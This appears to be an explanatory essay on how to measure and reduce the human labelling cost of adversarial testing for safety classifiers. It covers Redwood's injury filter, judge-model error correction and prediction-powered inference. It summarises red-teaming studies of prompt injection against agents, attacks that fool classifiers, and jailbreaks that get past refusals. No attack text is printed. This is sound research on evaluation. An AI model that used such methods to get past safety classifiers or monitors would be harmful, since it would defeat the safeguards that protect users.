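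The injury team retrained its classifier once during the handwritten attacks and once during the tool-assisted ones. Afterwards, the researchers thought they should have worked in many small batches and retrained after each. Every extra round adds a delay, because people have to write and label the examples before training can begin.

The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from a shortcut. The classifier may have learned to flag the odd style of the attack texts without getting better at recognizing injuries in general. Thousands of similar examples make such a shortcut easier to learn. With more rounds, the classifier would have blocked the texts with an obvious style, and contractors would have had to write attacks that looked like ordinary stories.

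The cost model doesn't include severity either. Contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to beat the last classifier, and many of their attacks were vague. The researcher who wrote the exploding-heart passage needed about an hour. At the invented wage, that is about $30 for a failure that no labeller would dispute, compared with $22 for a typical confirmed rewrite. One success by a skilled researcher isn't enough to establish a price, but a team worried about blatant failures might reasonably pay more for each example and accept fewer of them.

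Automatic attacks can be just as repetitive. Lal and colleagues also measured how often an attack produced a type of toxicity that was missing from the starting comments. Of the three methods whose results the paper gives for all five tests, Polyjuice fooled the classifier most often, but mostly with the types of toxicity it had started from. Another method prompted a language model to propose a new type first and then adapt the comment to it. Even in the best result from the five tests, only about 5% of texts both fooled the classifier and belonged to the missing type. These small percentages are rough because a second model classified the texts by type, with 76% to 86% accuracy.

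### Dividing the work in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies often use both human and automatic attackers. Several are about attacks on AI assistants rather than on safety classifiers, but they show what researchers now pay people to do.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Seven expert attackers worked a total of 144 hours and cost about $20,000, or $139 an hour. They covered 42 combinations of a task and an attacker's goal, at an average of about $480 each. Automatic attacks covered the same 42 and three more. The researchers counted a combination as compromised if any attack on it succeeded, human or automatic.

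The benchmark has its own check for whether an attack succeeded, so the $20,000 paid for ideas rather than labels. If the same experts attacked a text safety classifier, someone would also have to read what they wrote to judge whether the attack worked.

*IH-Challenge* (2026), which trains models to follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, used a larger and less specialized group of attackers. Each of 127 remote workers attacked ten combinations of a system and a task, usually with a bounty of $510 per combination. No worker got the same type of task twice, which limited how much they could reuse a trick. Their success rate fell from 36.2% against the original model to 11.7% against the retrained one, and to 7.1% when a monitor also checked the output. Workers made more attempts per task against the stronger systems, so the number of attempts per success rose by more than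 the success rates alone suggest.

It is hard to say whether people or programs give better value. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns against comparing them by number of attempts, because programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts but may still find more failures in less time. The average person is also a poor standard, because many entries in an open competition come from beginners or from people who submit the same thing repeatedly, while the best attackers are far more skilled. The paper concludes that a good evaluation needs both people and programs.

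When programs carry out all the attacks, people may label only a sample of the results. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examines tools that automatically attack a chatbot and report how often it fails. In one full scan, the chatbot's replies cost $14.86. To check the judge model that verified the results, the paper's first author labelled 200 replies and agreed with the model on 93% of them. At 50 cents each, those labels would have cost $100, almost seven times as much as the replies from the scan.

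In a more traditional arrangement, programs write the attacks, a filter removes some of them, and people check the rest. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* to build a test set for classifiers of Tibetan text. Three automatic attacks produced the candidates. To save on labelling, the researchers discarded any text in which the number of changed characters exceeded 10% of its length. Three annotators rated how closely each remaining text resembled the original on a scale from 1 to 5, and a text was kept only if all three gave it at least 4.

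The filter reduces the number of labels needed by removing every extensive rewrite before anyone reads it. That suits a study of changes that readers barely notice. In a test of an injury filter, removing extensive rewrites would discard ones like the X-ray sentence, as a strict similarity cut-off does.

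## Can fewer human labels do the same work?

The number of human labels a researcher needs depends on the question. A small random sample is enough to estimate what share of 10,000 candidates are still harmful, and using a judge model can reduce the number of human labels needed even further. But someone has to read a particular text to show that it is a real failure.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidates are harmful. A judge flags 180 of those 200, along with 120 of the 800 harmless ones. A researcher who knows how often the judge errs can calculate from the 300 flags that 200 texts are harmful. But the calculation doesn't show which 120 flags are wrong. However many other texts people label, each flagged text has only a 60% chance of being harmful, which is too low to report it as a failure or train on it as harmful.

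The judge saves some reading. A person has to read five candidates on average to find a harmful one when picking at random, but only 1.7 when picking from the flagged texts. That helps a researcher who needs one confirmed failure. To find all 200 harmful texts, they would still have to read the 700 unflagged ones to catch the last 20.

### Correcting a judge's count

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful texts it flags, here 90%. Its specificity is the share of harmless texts it leaves alone, here 85%. The share it flags is therefore

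*flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)*

Solving for the true share gives

*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

With 30% flagged, this is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%.

The formula dates from 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend using it instead of the judge's raw count in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. This judge's raw count of harmful texts is too high whenever the true share is below 60%. If none of the candidates were harmful, the judge would still flag 15% of them. Most texts that get past a strong classifier are harmless, so raw counts make strong classifiers look worse than they are.

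The correction also needs human labels to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose people label 400 random candidates and find 80 harmful and 320 harmless, and the judge then classifies 10,000 others. Lee and colleagues' formula gives the corrected estimate a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 2.4 percentage points. The 400 labels alone give a direct estimate of 20% with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, so the researcher would do better to use that estimate and ignore the judge.

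Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the labels alone, assuming it can read an unlimited number of texts. If the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless texts, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time to help. At 90% accuracy, it helps only if between 17% and 83% of the texts are harmful. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

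Weak judges do much worse, because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one. One judge in the jailbreak audit was right on only 51% of a balanced set of replies, so its divisor is 0.02, which multiplies every sampling error by 50.

### Adding a judge to a human sample

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human estimate and uses the judge to correct for an unlucky sample. People label a small random sample, and the judge reads both that sample and a much larger pile of unlabelled texts. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, describe a weighted version, which for a simple share is

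*estimate = h + w(b − a)*

Here *h* is the share of the sample that people called harmful, *a* is the share of the sample that the judge flagged, *b* is the share of the pile that the judge flagged, and *w* is a weight. The original version sets *w* to 1.

Suppose people call 21% of the 400 sampled texts harmful, and the judge flags 32% of the sample but 30% of the pile. The sample probably has a slightly higher share of harmful texts than the pile, so the human figure should come down a little. The plain version gives 21 + (30 − 32) = 19%. With a weight of 0.55 on the difference, the estimate is 21 + 0.55 × (30 − 32) = 19.9%.

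The judge's tendency to flag too much affects *a* and *b* equally, so it cancels out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased.

This table compares the methods using the same judge, 400 labels and 10,000 judged texts. The last column shows how many random human labels would be equally precise on their own.

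| Method | Standard error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.020 | 400 |
| Error-rate correction | 0.024 | 280 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 0.019 | 460 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.015 | 680 |

The plain version gains little because the judge disagrees with people on 14% of texts, and those disagreements add noise. A lower weight reduces the noise but keeps much of the judge's information. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the best weight is

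*w = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) Var(f))*

where *Y* is the human label, *f* is the judge's label, *n* is the size of the sample and *N* is the size of the pile. In this example it is 0.12 / (1.04 × 0.21), or 0.55.

Having the judge read more texts hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of texts, the 400 labels would be worth 700 instead of 680. A more accurate judge helps far more, as the next table shows. The table assumes that 20% of the texts are harmful, that the number of texts is unlimited and that the judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless texts.

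| Judge's accuracy | Worth of 400 labels, error-rate correction | Worth of 400 labels, prediction-powered with best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49 | 449 |
| 80% | 144 | 544 |
| 90% | 455 | 855 |
| 95% | 1,091 | 1,491 |
| 99% | 6,209 | 6,609 |

The two columns always differ by 400. The error-rate correction uses the human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate the share of harmful texts directly. Prediction-powered inference uses the labels for both purposes.

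*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding a judge is guaranteed to help only with large samples, although Angelopoulos and colleagues say their intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data". The researcher has to use the same few human labels to estimate how much weight to give the judge, and a bad estimate can add more error than the judge removes. For data that follow a bell curve, the judge helps only if its correlation with the human labels exceeds *1/√(n − 2)*, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.05 for 400. The rule for yes-or-no labels is more complicated, but the judge in this example, with a correlation of 0.65, is well above the minimum. The judge that scored 51% in the jailbreak audit would probably make an estimate from 400 labels slightly worse.

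Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to choose the weight and to compute the estimate can make the margin of error look too small. Their remedy is to split the labels in half, choose the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results.

### When the sample or the attack changes

Prediction-powered inference relies on the labelled texts being a random sample of the pile. Researchers often label a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts instead, because it shows both kinds of error clearly. There, people call 50% of the texts harmful and the example judge flags 52.5%, so the judge seems to overcount by only 2.5 points. Subtracting 2.5 points from the 30% it flags in the pile gives 27.5%, but the true share is 20%.

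The error-rate correction still gives 20%, because it measures the judge's error rate separately on each kind of text. Lee and colleagues chose it for this reason, despite its larger chance error. It instead assumes that the judge errs equally often on the labelled texts and on the pile, and a new attack can easily make that assumption false.

Suppose a researcher reuses the old error rates on a new attack, and the true share is still 20%:

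| Judge on the new attack | Flagged share | Corrected with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30% | 20% |
| Specificity falls from 85% to 75% | 38% | 31% |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 50% | 22% | 9% |

In the last row, the raw count is much closer to the truth than the corrected figure. The researcher would have no warning, because the standard error would be only about 0.006 if they treated the old error rates as exact. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would fail too. For example, its plain version would give 28% in the middle row. The safe course is to label a fresh random sample for every attack.

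Comparisons between models are even more prone to error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when researchers compare two models using one set of error rates for the judge. In one test, judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. For the judge Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. With shared error rates, one of the biology comparisons ranked the less accurate model first, with high confidence.

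A team that attacks its classifier before and after adversarial training makes the same kind of comparison. In the injury project, the rewrites that beat the better-trained classifiers tended to be milder and more ambiguous, so a judge would probably have made more mistakes on them. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model and reporting the difference. Measuring separately uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

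Researchers can also get a wrong answer just by choosing a different judge or prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time. A researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt.

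In tests by Baumann and colleagues, 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate, but the share of real effects that went undetected rose by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to a model and prompt in advance and report every combination they try. In research on classifier attacks, this would stop a team from trying several judges and reporting only the one that makes its new classifier look best.

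### Can a judge take an annotator's place?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a model judge is good enough to replace human labellers altogether. At least three people label the same modest set of items. The researcher sets aside each person in turn and checks whether that person or the model agrees better with the others. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. If it does at least as well as the person in half or more of these comparisons, the researcher can justify using it.

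This is a fairer standard than a fixed agreement rate, since people disagree with each other too. But it is easy to meet when agreement between people is low. On the attacked film reviews that Wang and colleagues collected, workers had an average kappa of only 0.26, so a judge could match a typical worker and still often be wrong.

Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier*, set a stricter condition for replacing annotators with a model. A company had annotators check a classifier that sorts customers' support messages into about 250 types of request. Tsymbalov paid highly qualified experts, who were too expensive for everyday use, to label a benchmark. A model could replace the annotators only if it matched or beat them on every measure when both were scored against the experts' labels. An injury project could run the same test using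 labels from the staff who wrote the definition.

With either test, the choice of texts matters as much as the pass mark. A judge can do well on typical harmful text and badly on the harmful texts that the classifier misses, so the people who set the test have to label candidates from the attack itself and repeat the test when the attack changes. Passing justifies the judge's labels only as a group, so a text that only the judge has labelled harmful is still just probably harmful.

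### Choosing which texts to label

People need fewer labels if they don't use most of them on obvious cases. In the example pile of 10,000 texts, the judge flags 3,000, and 60% of those are harmful. About 3% of the other 7,000 are harmful. A random sample of 400 would contain about 280 unflagged texts, nearly all of them harmless.

Suppose people instead label 225 flagged texts and 175 unflagged ones, and find 135 and 5 harmful. The researcher weights each result by the size of its group:

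*0.3 × 135/225 + 0.7 × 5/175 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20*

The standard error is about 0.013, and random sampling would need nearly 900 labels to match it. The sample favours flagged texts, but the researcher knows by how much and corrects for it. Labelling only flagged texts would give an estimate of 18% and miss every harmful text that the judge had passed.

Disagreement between classifiers can also help choose which examples people label, and it gave the injury team a small improvement per label. Filan contrasted this with an attempt to find uncertain cases for reward models, which predict what people will prefer. Those researchers had trouble separating cases the model hadn't learned from cases that were unclear in themselves. A label helps with the first kind, but people may be as divided as the classifiers over the second, as in the exchange with Raiden about slitting throats.

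A group of classifiers also takes a lot of computation to run, and people label only the texts its members disagree on, so they never see a text that every member gets wrong. If every classifier in the group passes the exploding-heart passage, nobody will label it. Researchers also can't estimate an overall rate from the disputed texts alone. If people find that 30% of those are harmful, the rate among the undisputed texts is still unknown.

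Tsymbalov used the model's own confidence in a similar way. The model answered with a single digit, and if the probability it gave that digit was below a threshold, the text went to a person. This suits customer messages, where nobody is trying to make the model confidently wrong. Someone attacking a safety classifier is trying to do that, and judges tend to repeat a classifier's confident mistakes. A team that uses confidence to reduce human labeling should still have people read a random sample of the cases where the judge was sure.

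### One test set for four classifiers

The injury project had to measure how often its whole system, the generator plus a filter, still produced an injury. Ziegler told Filan that having people label the sentences each of the four filters let through would have taken four times as many labels. The team had already collected two labels for each of about 100,000 unfiltered snippets, so it looked for a way to reuse them.

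Counting the injuries among the snippets that a filter passed wasn't enough. In use, the system keeps drawing sentences for a prompt until one passes, so violent prompts get a sentence just as calm ones do. In the test set, the filter rejects most of the sentences for violent prompts, so few of them are counted. The count therefore understates the failure rate in use if, as seems likely, the filter makes more mistakes on violent prompts.

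Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave each snippet a weight of

*w = 1 / (share of the prompt's sentences that the filter accepts)*

They estimated that share by having GPT-Neo write 100 more sentences for the prompt and running the filter on them, which needed no labels. The failure rate is the total weight of the accepted snippets that describe an injury, divided by the total weight of all accepted snippets.

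In this invented example, half of the prompts are calm and half are violent:

| Prompts | Snippets | Accepted | Injuries among the accepted | Weight of each snippet | Total weight of accepted snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1,000 | 900 | 0 | 1.11 | 1,000 |
| Violent | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 |

A plain count gives two injuries in 1,000 accepted snippets, or 0.2%. The weighted rate is 20/2,000, or 1%, which is correct because half of the system's sentences would follow violent prompts, and 2% of those would contain an injury.

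The method saved hundreds of thousands of labels but made the result depend heavily on a few snippets. The weights ranged from 1 to 100, and each filter missed only two or three injuries. The estimated failure rate for the last filter was 2.2 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.6. Ziegler and colleagues warn that this range is probably too narrow, since a single missed injury with a high weight could have raised the estimate substantially.

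The researchers reused another set of judgements to choose the filters' thresholds. For each prompt, contractors compared 4 to 100 pairs of unfiltered sentences and picked the better one in each pair. To estimate output quality at a given threshold, the researchers kept only the sentences that would have passed and counted how often contractors had preferred them. They could therefore test any number of thresholds without collecting more judgements. They then checked the chosen thresholds with new comparisons on 5,000 prompts, and the results supported the estimates.

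Labels can be reused this way because all four filters select from the same ordinary text. But an attacker tunes each text to one classifier, so attacks on the old classifier can't show how easily someone could find new attacks on its replacement.

### Tasks that a program can check

Researchers can also avoid human labels by changing the task, as Redwood did after the injury project. In the balanced-brackets task that Ziegler suggested, a program can correctly label a million strings in seconds, so researchers can check the label at every step of an attack. But the task lacks the ambiguity of judging injuries, because every string is either balanced or not. An attack can't produce a borderline case, and no string merely implies a missing bracket the way a text message about snow implies a wound.

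A less drastic option is to keep the original kind of text and alter it only by rules that should preserve the label. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) did this in *EST-PRM* with models that score each step of a maths solution. They made three kinds of change: adding steps that repeat earlier ones, reordering steps that don't depend on each other, and inserting phrases such as "clearly". None of these should make a correct solution wrong, so any change in the score is unjustified. A program labelled the original solutions by comparing their final answers with the known ones.

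Three expert annotators then checked 500 of the altered solutions without knowing which kind of change each one contained or how the models had scored it.

| Change | Final answer preserved | Reasoning preserved | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated steps | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Reordered steps | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confident phrases | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

More than one in nine reorderings broke the solution, even though the program tracked which steps depended on which. That failure rate is a good argument for spot checks. Shihab and colleagues discarded the solutions that failed, but checking 500 can't identify the bad ones among thousands that nobody read.

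For an injury filter, a rule can safely change Marta's name to Anna or add an unrelated sentence about the weather. It can't safely change Marta into a zombie, because the project's definition doesn't count injuries to zombies. Safe rules can reveal real weaknesses, as Eiras and colleagues found when they surrounded harmful replies with harmless text. But they test only the texts they can produce, and no simple rule turns the sentence about Marta's broken wrist into the one about the X-ray.

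*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests jailbreaks on harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, because it is hard to check whether a jailbroken chatbot's bomb instructions would work. The researchers made models refuse these questions, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. All the jailbreaks they tested got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. A judge that looked only for compliance would have counted many wrong answers as successes.

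This method measures whether answers given under a jailbreak are correct, which lay labellers can't judge for weapons instructions, and it doesn't require anyone to produce such instructions. But the researchers have to assume that a jailbreak damages answers about weapons roughly as much as answers about algebra. The method also can't show whether a rewritten story still contains an injury, because it measures only correctness.

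Ziegler told Filan that it was "very reasonable" to do research on tasks that a program can check, but he wanted to keep some that only people can check, because it is tempting to overuse an automatic checker. The swarm search that Mozes and colleagues tested needed about 141,000 queries per success. It would look practical on a bracket task, where checking each query takes almost no effort.
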